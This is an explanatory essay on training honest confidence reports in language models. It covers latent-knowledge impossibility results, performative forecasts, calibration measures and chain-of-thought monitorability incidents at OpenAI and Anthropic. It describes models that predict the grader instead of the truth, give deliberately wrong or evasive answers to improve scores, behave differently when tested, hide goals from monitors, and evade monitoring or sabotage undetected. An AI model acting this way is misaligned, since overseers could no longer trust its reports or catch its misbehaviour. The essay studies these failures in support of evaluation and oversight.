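Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They draw the training set-up as a causal influence diagram, a graph showing which variables affect which, with separate nodes for the model's answer and its reward. In their example, a model receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. The developers have the same measurements but no record of sunshine. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the model may be able to infer it. But the graph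 has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers can't base a reward on what they don't observe.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it gives the variable's real value, and honest if it gives the value the model considers most probable. If a football linesman who is right 99% of the time makes a wrong call, a referee who repeats it is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes.

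Rewarding true answers leads to honesty if developers can check every answer reliably. A model that gets 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one maximises its expected reward by giving the answer it considers most likely. This works even if the model is uncertain or mistaken about the world.

For a sufficiently capable model, honest and truthful answers can also be identical. Friedl and colleagues prove this for cases where the model's observations determine the answer with certainty. They rely on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent able to act nearly optimally under many changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of it. Once the errors in that causal model are small enough, the agent considers the true value the most probable.

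### What the impossibility result proves

If the grader's mistakes during training are predictable from what the model observes, every model that answers optimally is dishonest. Suppose, using the numbers from the earlier example, that a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "yes" being the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, but only 0.4 to the grader accepting "yes". Its expected reward is higher if it answers "no", which has a 0.6 probability of being accepted. Friedl and colleagues call such a model an evaluation simulator.

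Their impossibility theorem concerns a grader that makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other questions. In their example, a human engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and every training label is right. A model could learn to predict whether the code is correct, or it could become an evaluation simulator, which predicts what the engineer would conclude. Both policies give the same answers on the training examples, so they get the same reward. They differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. If training does not favor one policy over another when both are optimal on the training questions, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

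The abstract states the result more broadly, as a limit on any training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the model's behaviour. The proof depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, which means that training may return any optimal policy. Since the simulator is one of these policies, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training returns the simulator. Real training isn't indifferent, because the starting weights and the algorithm make some policies easier to reach than others, and the theorem doesn't show whether honest policies are among the easier ones.

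The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use the model's internal activations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. These methods may have the same problem, because a probe fitted to the engineer's labels could learn to detect code that the engineer would approve just as easily as correct code.

Several other assumptions make the developers' task easier than it is in practice. The developers and the model are assumed to share the same variables and understand each question the same way, and the model is assumed never to be mistaken about what it observes. The results on capable models and on predictable mistakes also assume that the answer affects only the reward, so they don't cover reports that change the outcome.

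### How far the result applies to confidence reports

Friedl and colleagues define honesty for a single best guess, not for a probability. By their definition, a model that answers "yes" is equally honest whether it considers "yes" 51% or 99% likely. They leave reporting probabilities to research on proper scoring rules. Their proof that honesty and truthfulness coincide also applies only where the observations determine the answer, and a confidence report is least useful there.

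The argument behind the impossibility theorem also applies to confidence reports. One model could learn to report the probability that its answer is right, and another the probability that the grader would accept it. If the grader is always right during training, both get the same Brier penalty on every training question.

This difference has little practical effect on checkable questions. If the stored answer to a mathematics problem is correct, a model's answer is right exactly when it matches the stored one. The same is true of new problems with reliable answers, so a developer who uses the model's reported confidence only on such problems doesn't need to know which policy the model learned.

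The difference matters when a developer trains the model on checkable questions and then relies on its confidence elsewhere. Suppose the model is trained on short programs that engineers can review reliably, and then reports 80% confidence that a large program has no security flaw. That could be its estimate of the chance that the program is safe, or of the chance that a typical reviewer would find nothing wrong. The model could be well calibrated on the short programs in either case, because reviewers are reliable there. To tell the two apart, the developer needs to test the model on programs that an ordinary reviewer gets wrong and a more careful check gets right.

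### Reports that change the outcome

A correct label doesn't ensure an honest report if the report affects the event. Suppose that reporting probability q makes the event happen with probability 0.2 + 0.6q. The expected Brier penalty is then

(0.2 + 0.6q)(1 − q)² + (0.8 − 0.6q)q² = 0.2 + 0.2q − 0.2q².

The only report that matches the resulting probability is 50%, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. It also has the highest penalty:

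| Report | Resulting probability | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for remaining uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

An extreme report is less accurate, but it makes the event more predictable, and the second effect is larger. The uncertainty column shows the p(1 − p) term, which gave the model an incentive to make deliberate errors under a Brier penalty alone. The model changed p in that case by choosing a different answer, whereas here it changes p through the report.

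A weaker influence causes a smaller distortion. If the event's probability is 0.72 + 0.1q, where q is the reported probability, the accurate report is 80%. But reporting about 84% gives the lowest expected penalty, and makes the event about 80.4% likely. With a Brier penalty and a straight-line relationship, the report with the lowest expected penalty is always 0% or 100% once the slope exceeds one half.

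Machine-learning researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes performative predictions. A model's confidence in an answer it has already written usually isn't one, because it can't change whether the answer is true. But it can change the label if the grader sees it. Leng and colleagues found that reward models give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence. Suppose the grader accepts an answer with probability 0.2 + 0.6q, where q is the stated confidence. The expected reward under RLCR is then 0.4q + 0.2q², which is highest when the model reports 100%, even though the grader will accept only 80% of such answers. Hiding the confidence from the grader removes this incentive.

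CoCA is harder to protect because the model states its confidence before solving the problem, so the number can affect the solution. Public forecasts of elections, prices or epidemics can also affect how people act.

### What a different scoring rule can repair

Replacing the Brier score with another proper score doesn't solve the problem in general. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every strictly proper score there are cases where the only accurate report isn't the best one, even when the forecast influences the event only weakly. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best report is almost never exactly accurate unless it is at an extreme.

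For yes-or-no events, a short calculation explains why. Let f(q) be the event's probability after a report of q, and let G(q) be the expected score of an honest report when the true probability is q. If the best report lies between 0% and 100%, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

q − f(q) = f′(q) · G′(q)/G″(q).

The left-hand side is the inaccuracy of the best report. It is zero only if the report has no influence at that point or G is flat there. For the Brier score, G is flat only at 50%.

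The formula also suggests correcting the problem with a score that makes G′/G″ small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no events with limited influence, a suitable score can bring the highest-scoring report as close as desired to an accurate one. They prove this is impossible for forecasts over more than two outcomes. In simulations with a score equivalent to the Brier score, inaccuracies above 5–10% were common.

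The repair can use a score with G(q) = e^(kq), for which the ratio G′/G″ is 1/k. With k = 20 in the example above, the best report is 57.5%, and the event then has a probability of 54.5%. This is much better than reporting 0% or 100%. However, the penalty for a small misstatement near 90% is then about nine million times the penalty for the same misstatement near 10%, so training would hardly correct low reports. The score is also always higher when the event happens, which rewards the model for promoting the event by other means.

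Changing how the model learns from outcomes can work better than changing the score. Suppose the developer publishes a forecast, records how often the event happens, trains the model to predict that frequency and repeats the process. In the example, a report of 90% makes the event 74% likely, so the next report is 74%. The reports after that are about 64% and 59%, and they approach 50%. Each round treats the recorded outcomes as fixed, so training doesn't reward the model for influencing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to accurate or nearly accurate reports. Reinforcement learning that publishes different forecasts and rewards each one on its own outcome does reward the model for influencing outcomes.

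An accurate report may still not be the one people would want. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and the forecast affects how likely the run is. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate. Repeated fitting leads to 10% if the starting forecast is below 60%, and to 90% if it is above. Both forecasts are honest, but the run is nine times as likely with the 90% forecast.

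If the event can happen more than once under the same conditions, the developer can remove the reward for making it predictable. Let y₁ and y₂ be two independent outcomes after the same report, each 1 or 0. The expected value of (q − y₁)(q − y₂) is (q − f(q))², which measures the report's inaccuracy but not the outcome's uncertainty. With this product as the penalty, the best report in the example is 50%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) develops scores based on this principle. A developer could apply it to CoCA by sampling two solutions after the same stated confidence, but not to a bank run, which can't be repeated under the same conditions.

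### Conditional forecasts

Sometimes no accurate report exists. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which the government imposes social distancing only if the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents them. Many infections are therefore impossible if the forecast is above 50% and certain if it isn't.

The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a separate probability for each policy, here 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Both stay correct whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues show that conditioning on a variable works when the forecast affects the outcome only through that variable. If a forecaster knows only which variables can affect which, this is also the only condition that guarantees a correct forecast.

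Standard proper scores can still reward false conditional forecasts, because the developer observes the outcome of only one action. Suppose treatment A has a 60% chance of success and treatment B has 10%, and a doctor chooses whichever has the higher forecast. If the model reports these chances honestly, the doctor chooses A and the model's expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If it reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the doctor chooses B, the expected penalty falls to 0.09, and the false forecast goes unnoticed because nobody tries A.

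Adding a reward of 1 for a successful treatment removes this incentive. The reward is then 0.36 for the honest forecasts and 0.01 for the false ones, as under RLCR. Boeken and colleagues prove a more general result for forecaster rewards that combine the decision-maker's benefit with a proper score. In this example, however, the model could report anything below 60% for B without changing its reward.

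*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 2011 proof by Yiling Chen and co-authors that scores can elicit accurate conditional forecasts if the decision-maker chooses at random and every action has some chance of being picked. A doctor would then have to give some patients the worse treatment. The paper instead proposes having several models compete in a zero-sum game. If each model's reward is its score minus a rival's, a model gains nothing by steering the doctor towards a treatment with a predictable outcome when the rival can predict that outcome equally well. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simple class of scores that discourages forecasters from manipulating yes-or-no events, in a setting that includes audits.

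### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that addresses both grader error and performative prediction. Its Scientist AI Predictor would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. The paper calls the predictor disinterested because its training is meant to give it no stake in the effects of its predictions.

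The training target is a Bayesian posterior. The designers start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to causal models of the world, and update it on the dataset. The training objective must be zero when every answer matches the posterior and positive otherwise. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the prior is poor or the data is incomplete, but its answers shouldn't depend on whether anyone will like them.

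The designers would label the data to keep the truth separate from what people say about it, a process called contextualisation. They would enter a direct measurement or a proven result as a fact, and most other text as a record that a particular source made a claim. An encyclopedia's date for the Suez Canal would become "the encyclopedia states that the canal opened in 1869". "The canal opened in 1869" is a separate, unobserved statement, and the Predictor infers its probability from all the evidence. In the opening example, such a Predictor could give 90% for "the answer is right" and 40% for "the grader will accept the answer".

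Bengio and colleagues also ban any training signal that depends on the consequences of releasing the Predictor's answers. The ban covers the objective, the update rule and the choice between checkpoints (saved versions of the model). Developers cannot reward an answer for its effect on users, or choose a checkpoint because its forecasts turned out best after release. The Predictor may still learn to predict consequences, and developers may add later events to the dataset for a new training run.

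The ban seems to rule out rewarding a published forecast according to the outcome it influenced, but to allow scoring a model's confidence against a stored answer, because the reported number doesn't change that answer. The ban covers selection by developers as well as rewards, so it is broader than a requirement to separate the reward for the answer from the reward for the confidence.

For performative predictions, the design treats the release of a number as an action and asks what would happen if someone took it. A released probability q should satisfy

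q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where Q is the Predictor's probability for event y in context x. In the example with 0.2 + 0.6q, only 50% satisfies this condition. Ordinary code around the Predictor, called a scaffold, searches for such values. If there are several, it chooses by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. In the bank example, this would probably be 10%. If there are none, the scaffold can release the value that comes closest, or nothing. In the epidemic example, the closest value is 50%, which is still wrong by 50 percentage points, so a conditional forecast would be more useful.

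This arrangement doesn't remove the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts. It moves the choice from the model's training to a rule that people can inspect.

### What Bengio and colleagues prove and assume

Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal posterior has a formal version of disinterest. Rearranging future events in a way that preserves the past and all prior probabilities doesn't change its answers. They require training to respect the same symmetry but don't prove that a particular algorithm does. The symmetry also doesn't prevent all steering. In their example of a number that drifts left or right, it rules out steering towards a target on one side but allows steering towards the centre.

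Their main safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if its released answers would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen threshold, even with a safety filter in place. They group Predictors by training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. The chance of a dangerous Predictor at any point in training is then at most C × R.

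If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the limit is one in a million. If C is a billion, the limit is 1 and the theorem gives no assurance. The theorem requires only that C be finite, so the safety case depends on a separate argument that C is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should be, because training has no direct signal that favours dangerous Predictors. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

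Bengio and colleagues' case for accuracy also assumes that the trained Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask, and that it learns the intended meaning of statements about unobserved facts. Their safety case also requires the ideal posterior, with its filter, to be safe enough. The choice of target does not guarantee any of these conditions.

They present only a design. They specify what contextualisation must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it, and they leave empirical validation to future work. The Predictor also isn't meant to start from an existing language model, so results from today's confidence training would be only indirect evidence about it.

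### Whether the predictor solves the problem of latent knowledge

The most serious objection for confidence reports is that the Predictor might misinterpret statements of fact. Its training data rarely shows whether a disputed claim is true, so it could learn that "X is true" means "careful sources would accept X". The two interpretations can agree on every verified fact in the data and still differ where careful sources are wrong. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. The two papers share an author, Francis Rhys Ward.

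Bengio and colleagues reply that whenever a source asserts a claim, the Predictor must include the claim's truth as a possible explanation for the assertion. A single fact can explain measurements, translations and statements by many independent people, so they expect the intended meaning to fit the data more simply than a substitute would. Training would then tend to favor honesty, contrary to what the impossibility theorem assumes. This tendency is weakest where nearly all sources share the same mistake, because the substitute then explains their statements just as well. Bengio and colleagues accept that they only partly solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

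They add that their safety argument doesn't need a full solution, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot whose filter would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users before serious harm occurred. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and the errors might well not be independent. If the Predictor treated "this message is harmless" as meaning "a reviewer would find this message harmless", that one mistake could cause all 10,000 errors. Such a Predictor should have a higher training loss if training tests these judgements against reliable evidence, but the developer lacks such evidence when the truth can't be checked.

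The safety theorem also offers little help to someone who wants to rely on a single confidence report, because it concerns coordinated harm and explicitly excludes honest, isolated mistakes. A Predictor could satisfy the theorem and still report 90% confidence in a false claim that most sources repeat.

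## Testing whether a confidence signal has been corrupted

Several kinds of distortion improve a model's calibration score, so a good score after training doesn't show that its confidence reports are still useful. A developer needs to compare the model before and after training on several measures, and at least one of them should be a measure that was not used to train the model or to choose between versions of it.

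### The test in order

Before training, the developer chooses the questions, the prompt that asks for a confidence, the sampling settings and the grader, then keeps them fixed. The untrained model answers every question several times, say eight. For each answer, the developer stores the full text, the stated confidence, the grader's verdict, the length and whether the model refused. Averages aren't enough, because the developer may later suspect that answers have become vague or evasive and need the individual answers to check.

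Without a baseline, testers can blame training for miscalibration that was already there. Ma and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3 in every existing model they tested on two sets of competition problems. Li and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that hadn't been through confidence training. It got 14% of mathematics problems right and had an ECE of 0.77, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 91%.

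The test questions should include some that resemble the training questions and some that don't. If the model's average confidence is about the same on easy school problems as on hard competition problems, it has probably learned its usual success rate in training rather than how to judge a question. A few hundred questions on which ordinary graders make mistakes also help, if someone can check those answers more carefully.

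Next, the developer picks a held-out signal. New questions are the simplest choice, but a different kind of measurement gives better protection, because training can distort the stated number on new questions in the same way as on old ones. One option is agreement across repeated samples. If six of eight answers say that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, agreement is 75%. Other options are the probability of the answer tokens and a probe that the developer refits after training. Ordinary training changes these signals too, but a reward for the stated number doesn't act on them directly. A method that rewards majority answers acts directly on agreement, so it needs a different held-out signal.

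After training, the developer repeats the measurements and compares them with the baseline, separately for familiar and new questions. A second training run with the confidence reward set to zero, like the one suggested for measuring spillover in DCPO, shows which changes come from that reward.

The final check is to read a sample of the answers, especially those that were right before training and wrong afterwards, those that are unusually short, and those with a stated confidence near 0%. Li and colleagues' model gave refusals after training on confidence alone, and refusals like these would probably appear in all three groups.

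### Readings for each kind of distortion

No single reading covers every distortion, and some readings improve when the model gets worse:

| Distortion | What changes | What can still look good |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that are too high or too low | Average confidence moves away from accuracy, while agreement across samples stays about the same | Accuracy, AUROC |
| Nearly the same report for every answer | AUROC falls towards 0.5 | ECE |
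| Deliberately wrong or evasive answers | Accuracy falls, refusals rise and answers get shorter | ECE, Brier score, AUROC |
| Vaguer answers | Readers find fewer specific claims | Accuracy and all confidence measures |
| Spillover from the answer reward to the reports | Reports change in a run that never scores them, and agreement rises on wrong answers | ECE, if accuracy rises |
| Spillover from the confidence reward to the answers | Accuracy is lower than in the run without a confidence reward | ECE, Brier score |
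| Reports that predict the grader | Confidence no longer matches a more careful check | Every measure based on the original grader |

The readings are most useful together. Shorter answers with the same accuracy may only mean that the model is less wordy. If shorter answers come with more refusals and a better Brier score, the model may be avoiding hard questions. When ECE improves but AUROC doesn't, the model has probably corrected its overall level of confidence without getting better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

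### Why a perfect ECE proves little

Consider again the model with a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. It could report those chances, or it could report 60% every time. It could also answer the hard half with something certain to be wrong and report 0%. The table shows the measures for each policy, with the last column giving the average ECE that an evaluator would find with only 100 answers:

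| Policy | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE, unlimited answers | Average ECE, 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 60% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.039 |
| Reports 90% or 30%, correctly | 60% | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Evades the hard half and reports 0% there | 45% | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.017 |

With unlimited answers, ECE is the same for all three policies. The Brier score and AUROC distinguish the informative reports from the constant 60%, but both are even better for the evasive model, which has given up a quarter of its correct answers. Detecting that loss requires measuring accuracy or reading the answers.

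The last column shows that, with 100 answers, honest and informative reports have a slightly worse ECE than a constant report of 60%. The constant reporter puts all its answers in one group, so chance errors largely cancel. The informative model splits its answers into two smaller groups, and the chance error in each group counts separately.

The penalty grows with the number of groups. Suppose a model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and it reports each one perfectly. With 100 answers in ten groups, its ECE will be about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.04 if it always reports 50%, which puts every answer in one group. With 1,000 answers, the figures are about 0.03 and 0.01. An ECE of 0.10 on a small test can therefore come entirely from noise, and a developer shouldn't compare ECE values from tests of different sizes.

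### Calibration measures that favour the truth

A calibration measure is truthful if its expected value is lowest when the predictor reports the true probabilities. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) introduced this requirement. It isn't enough alone, because a measure that is always zero meets it. A useful measure also has to approach zero for calibrated reports as the sample grows, and stay above zero for miscalibrated ones. The Brier score is truthful but doesn't approach zero for calibrated reports. In the table, it stays at 0.15 for the honest reports regardless of the number of answers.

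*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that ECE and the other known measures all have the flaw in the last example. Replacing all of a predictor's reports with their average never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes, and often lowers it. In the paper's most extreme case, the true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3, and an evaluator computes ECE without grouping nearby reports. Each honest report is then compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, so ECE is at least 1/3. If the predictor reports 50% every time instead, ECE shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

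Their main result is a measure without this flaw, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). Let r₁, …, r_T be the reports on T answers and y₁, …, y_T the outcomes, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The evaluator takes these steps:

1. Draw a threshold at random between 0 and 1, and split the answers into those with reports below it and those with reports at or above it.
2. Add up r − y within each group and square each total.
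3. Add the two squares and divide by T².
4. Average the result over all possible thresholds.

If p_t is the true chance that answer t is right, the expected value is

E[ATB(r, y)] = ATB(r, p) + (1/T²) Σ p_t(1 − p_t).

The first term on the right measures how far the reports are from the true chances, and is zero when r = p. The second is chance variation, which doesn't depend on the reports. Honest reports therefore have the lowest expected error.

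The variances of independent outcomes add up to the same total however the evaluator groups them. A squared version of ECE lacks this property because it divides by the size of each group. Each group then contributes noise of about p(1 − p)/T, so a model whose reports fill ten groups gets roughly ten times the noise of a model that always reports the same number. Hartline and colleagues also describe a simpler fix, which sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of equal size before squaring the gaps.

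For 100 randomly drawn questions from the example, the expected ATB is 0.0015 for the correct reports of 90% and 30% and 0.0024 for the constant 60%, so the correct reports now score better. However, both values approach zero as the number of answers grows, because the constant reports are also calibrated. ATB removes the advantage of vague reports but doesn't replace AUROC or the Brier score.

A model can still evade ATB, because the proof that ATB is truthful takes the events as given, whereas a language model chooses the answer that its confidence refers to. The model can lower its expected ATB to 0.00045 by answering the hard half of the questions wrongly and reporting 0% confidence in those answers, since p(1 − p) is then zero for them. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that, for predictions with several possible answers, a truthful measure for yes-or-no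 events is no longer truthful when an evaluator applies it only to the reported confidence.

The order of the questions can also matter, because a forecaster that learns each outcome before its next report can use later reports to cancel earlier errors. For example, if it has reported 60% ten times and been right eight times, it can bring the success rate for those reports down to 60% by also reporting 60% on about seven answers that have only a 30% chance of being right. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* already covered forecasts made in sequence. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) counts a measure for such forecasts as truthful only if no strategy has a lower expected error than reporting each outcome's true probability given the earlier outcomes. A developer can avoid the problem by asking every question in a fresh conversation, with no feedback on earlier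 answers.

### How many answers the test needs

If a model is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n independent answers is √(0.8 × 0.2/n). With 256 answers this is 0.025, so two standard errors give a margin of 0.05. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers, or 1,024.

Comparing results from before and after training takes more answers if the developer uses different questions each time, because both measurements are noisy. Each then needs 512 answers for a margin of 0.05 on the difference. If the developer asks the same questions both times and the verdict changes on 10% of them, about equally often in each direction, 160 questions are enough for the same margin.

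Measuring calibration takes more answers than measuring accuracy, because the evaluator needs a success rate for each level of confidence. Splitting 256 answers evenly among ten confidence groups leaves about 26 in each, so the measured accuracy of a group near 80% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

Repeated answers to one question aren't independent, so they provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions. Ma and colleagues' test on AIME24 used 240 answers, eight for each problem. If the correlation between verdicts on the same problem is 0.5, those 240 answers provide only as much information as about 53 independent ones. At 40% accuracy, the margin of error is then 0.13. Ma and colleagues measured a rise of 0.05 in PCE during GRPO training, which is well within that margin, although using the same problems throughout removes some of the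 noise. The rise in average confidence is more certain because it doesn't depend on which answers were right.

Rare failures are the hardest to detect. If a developer finds no evasive answers in a sample of 256, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that answers a million questions a day would give about 12,000 evasive answers daily.

### How selection uses up a held-out signal

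Suppose a team has ten versions of a model, all with a true AUROC of 0.70, and measures each with a standard error of 0.02. The highest of ten independent normal measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring version appears to have an AUROC of about 0.73. With 100 versions, the apparent gain is 0.05. Measuring the top-scoring version again on new questions would give about 0.70.

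If the versions really differ, some of the lead is real. If the true differences also have a standard deviation of 0.02, the best reading is about 0.044 above the average, and about half of that lead will remain when the team measures the version again.

Choosing among checkpoints from a single training run has the same effect. A developer might keep the reported confidence out of every reward, save a checkpoint every 50 steps and release the one with the best held-out AUROC. The reported confidence then affects which model is released, even though it was never used to compute the gradient. This is why Bengio and colleagues' rules for a disinterested predictor cover the choice of checkpoints as well as the training objective.

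Retraining until a model passes the held-out test can select for corruption that the test doesn't detect. Suppose every training run corrupts the model's confidence reports, the test misses the corruption 10% of the time, and the team releases the first model that passes. If the results are independent, the chance that a corrupted model passes within ten runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

When a model fails a test and a later version passes, the pass is reasonable evidence of a fix if the team found and corrected a cause, such as a Brier penalty with too much weight. It is much weaker evidence if they only changed the random seed and tried again. Anyone judging the final result therefore needs to know how many versions the team tried and what changed between them.

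A team can use one set of questions for everyday decisions and give another to people who don't train the model, who open it only after the team has settled on a version. If that version fails, the team can go back to training, but the next version needs a new sealed set because the failure has influenced the team's decisions.

### Distortions that the test can miss

Even when a test is large and uses a signal kept out of training, its results apply only to the kinds of question it includes. The test also can't show whether the model revised its internal estimate or only changed the number it states. Where nobody can check the truth, it can't distinguish an accurate report from one that predicts the grader's judgment.

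A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then report its confidence more carefully than it does in ordinary use, and the test results would look normal. One check is to grade a sample of answers from real use and compare how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy there and on the test. This can reveal a difference but not its cause, because users and testers ask different questions.

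### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

Developers face a similar problem with a model's chain of thought. They read it to detect cheating and other misbehaviour, but it becomes less useful for this if training rewards reasoning that looks good. OpenAI wants to preserve what it calls "monitorability", which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

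OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Its guidelines include hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. For a confidence report, the equivalent of hiding the reasoning is to hide the stated number from whatever grades the answer.

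Both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken this rule by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how graders saw the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, including 1.5% of the trajectories (complete records of an attempt) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this error went unnoticed for a long time, and that an earlier one had affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes.

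OpenAI then checked whether the exposure had done damage. It compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't, and it tracked a monitorability score over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it also repeated the training. None of these checks found a clear effect. Redwood Research judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the exposure would otherwise have caused.

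These checks could still miss effects that are very small or rare. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ slightly, so the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. The review also describes a hypothetical model that mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and gets a lower reward each time. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing its monitorability score. Such mentions would occur in about 15 of every million trajectories (the review's figure of 150 is a multiplication error). In a test with 256 answers, a remark that occurs in 0.1% of them would be absent 77% of the time even before training, so its disappearance would go unnoticed.

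OpenAI also deliberately trained models with graders that responded to the reasoning, and found that various amounts of this training didn't change the properties it measured, including how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties, but expects others to change at different speeds. Hiding the reasoning from graders wouldn't prevent training on text from earlier models or spillover from rewards on the output, and Redwood considers it plausible that either affects monitorability more than the accidental exposure did.

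OpenAI's most capable released model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. Most of this evidence comes from tests with such instructions, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. It still concluded that developers need ways to audit models that don't rely only on the chain of thought.

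OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, the same drop could occur if Astra misbehaved just as often but was half as easy to catch. OpenAI's other alignment tests point to a real improvement, but the number of flags is weaker evidence of it than it would be if monitorability had stayed constant.

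To make such changes visible, OpenAI has published much of its monitorability test suite and added results for earlier models back to o3 as a baseline for later ones. Some of the tests use private data, so outsiders can't repeat all of them. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. These are sensible precautions, but if OpenAI uses a monitorability score to help decide which models advance, the score is no longer a held-out signal.

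Outside assessors could test whether training has corrupted a confidence signal. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine training checkpoints, training data and records of interventions to assess whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.
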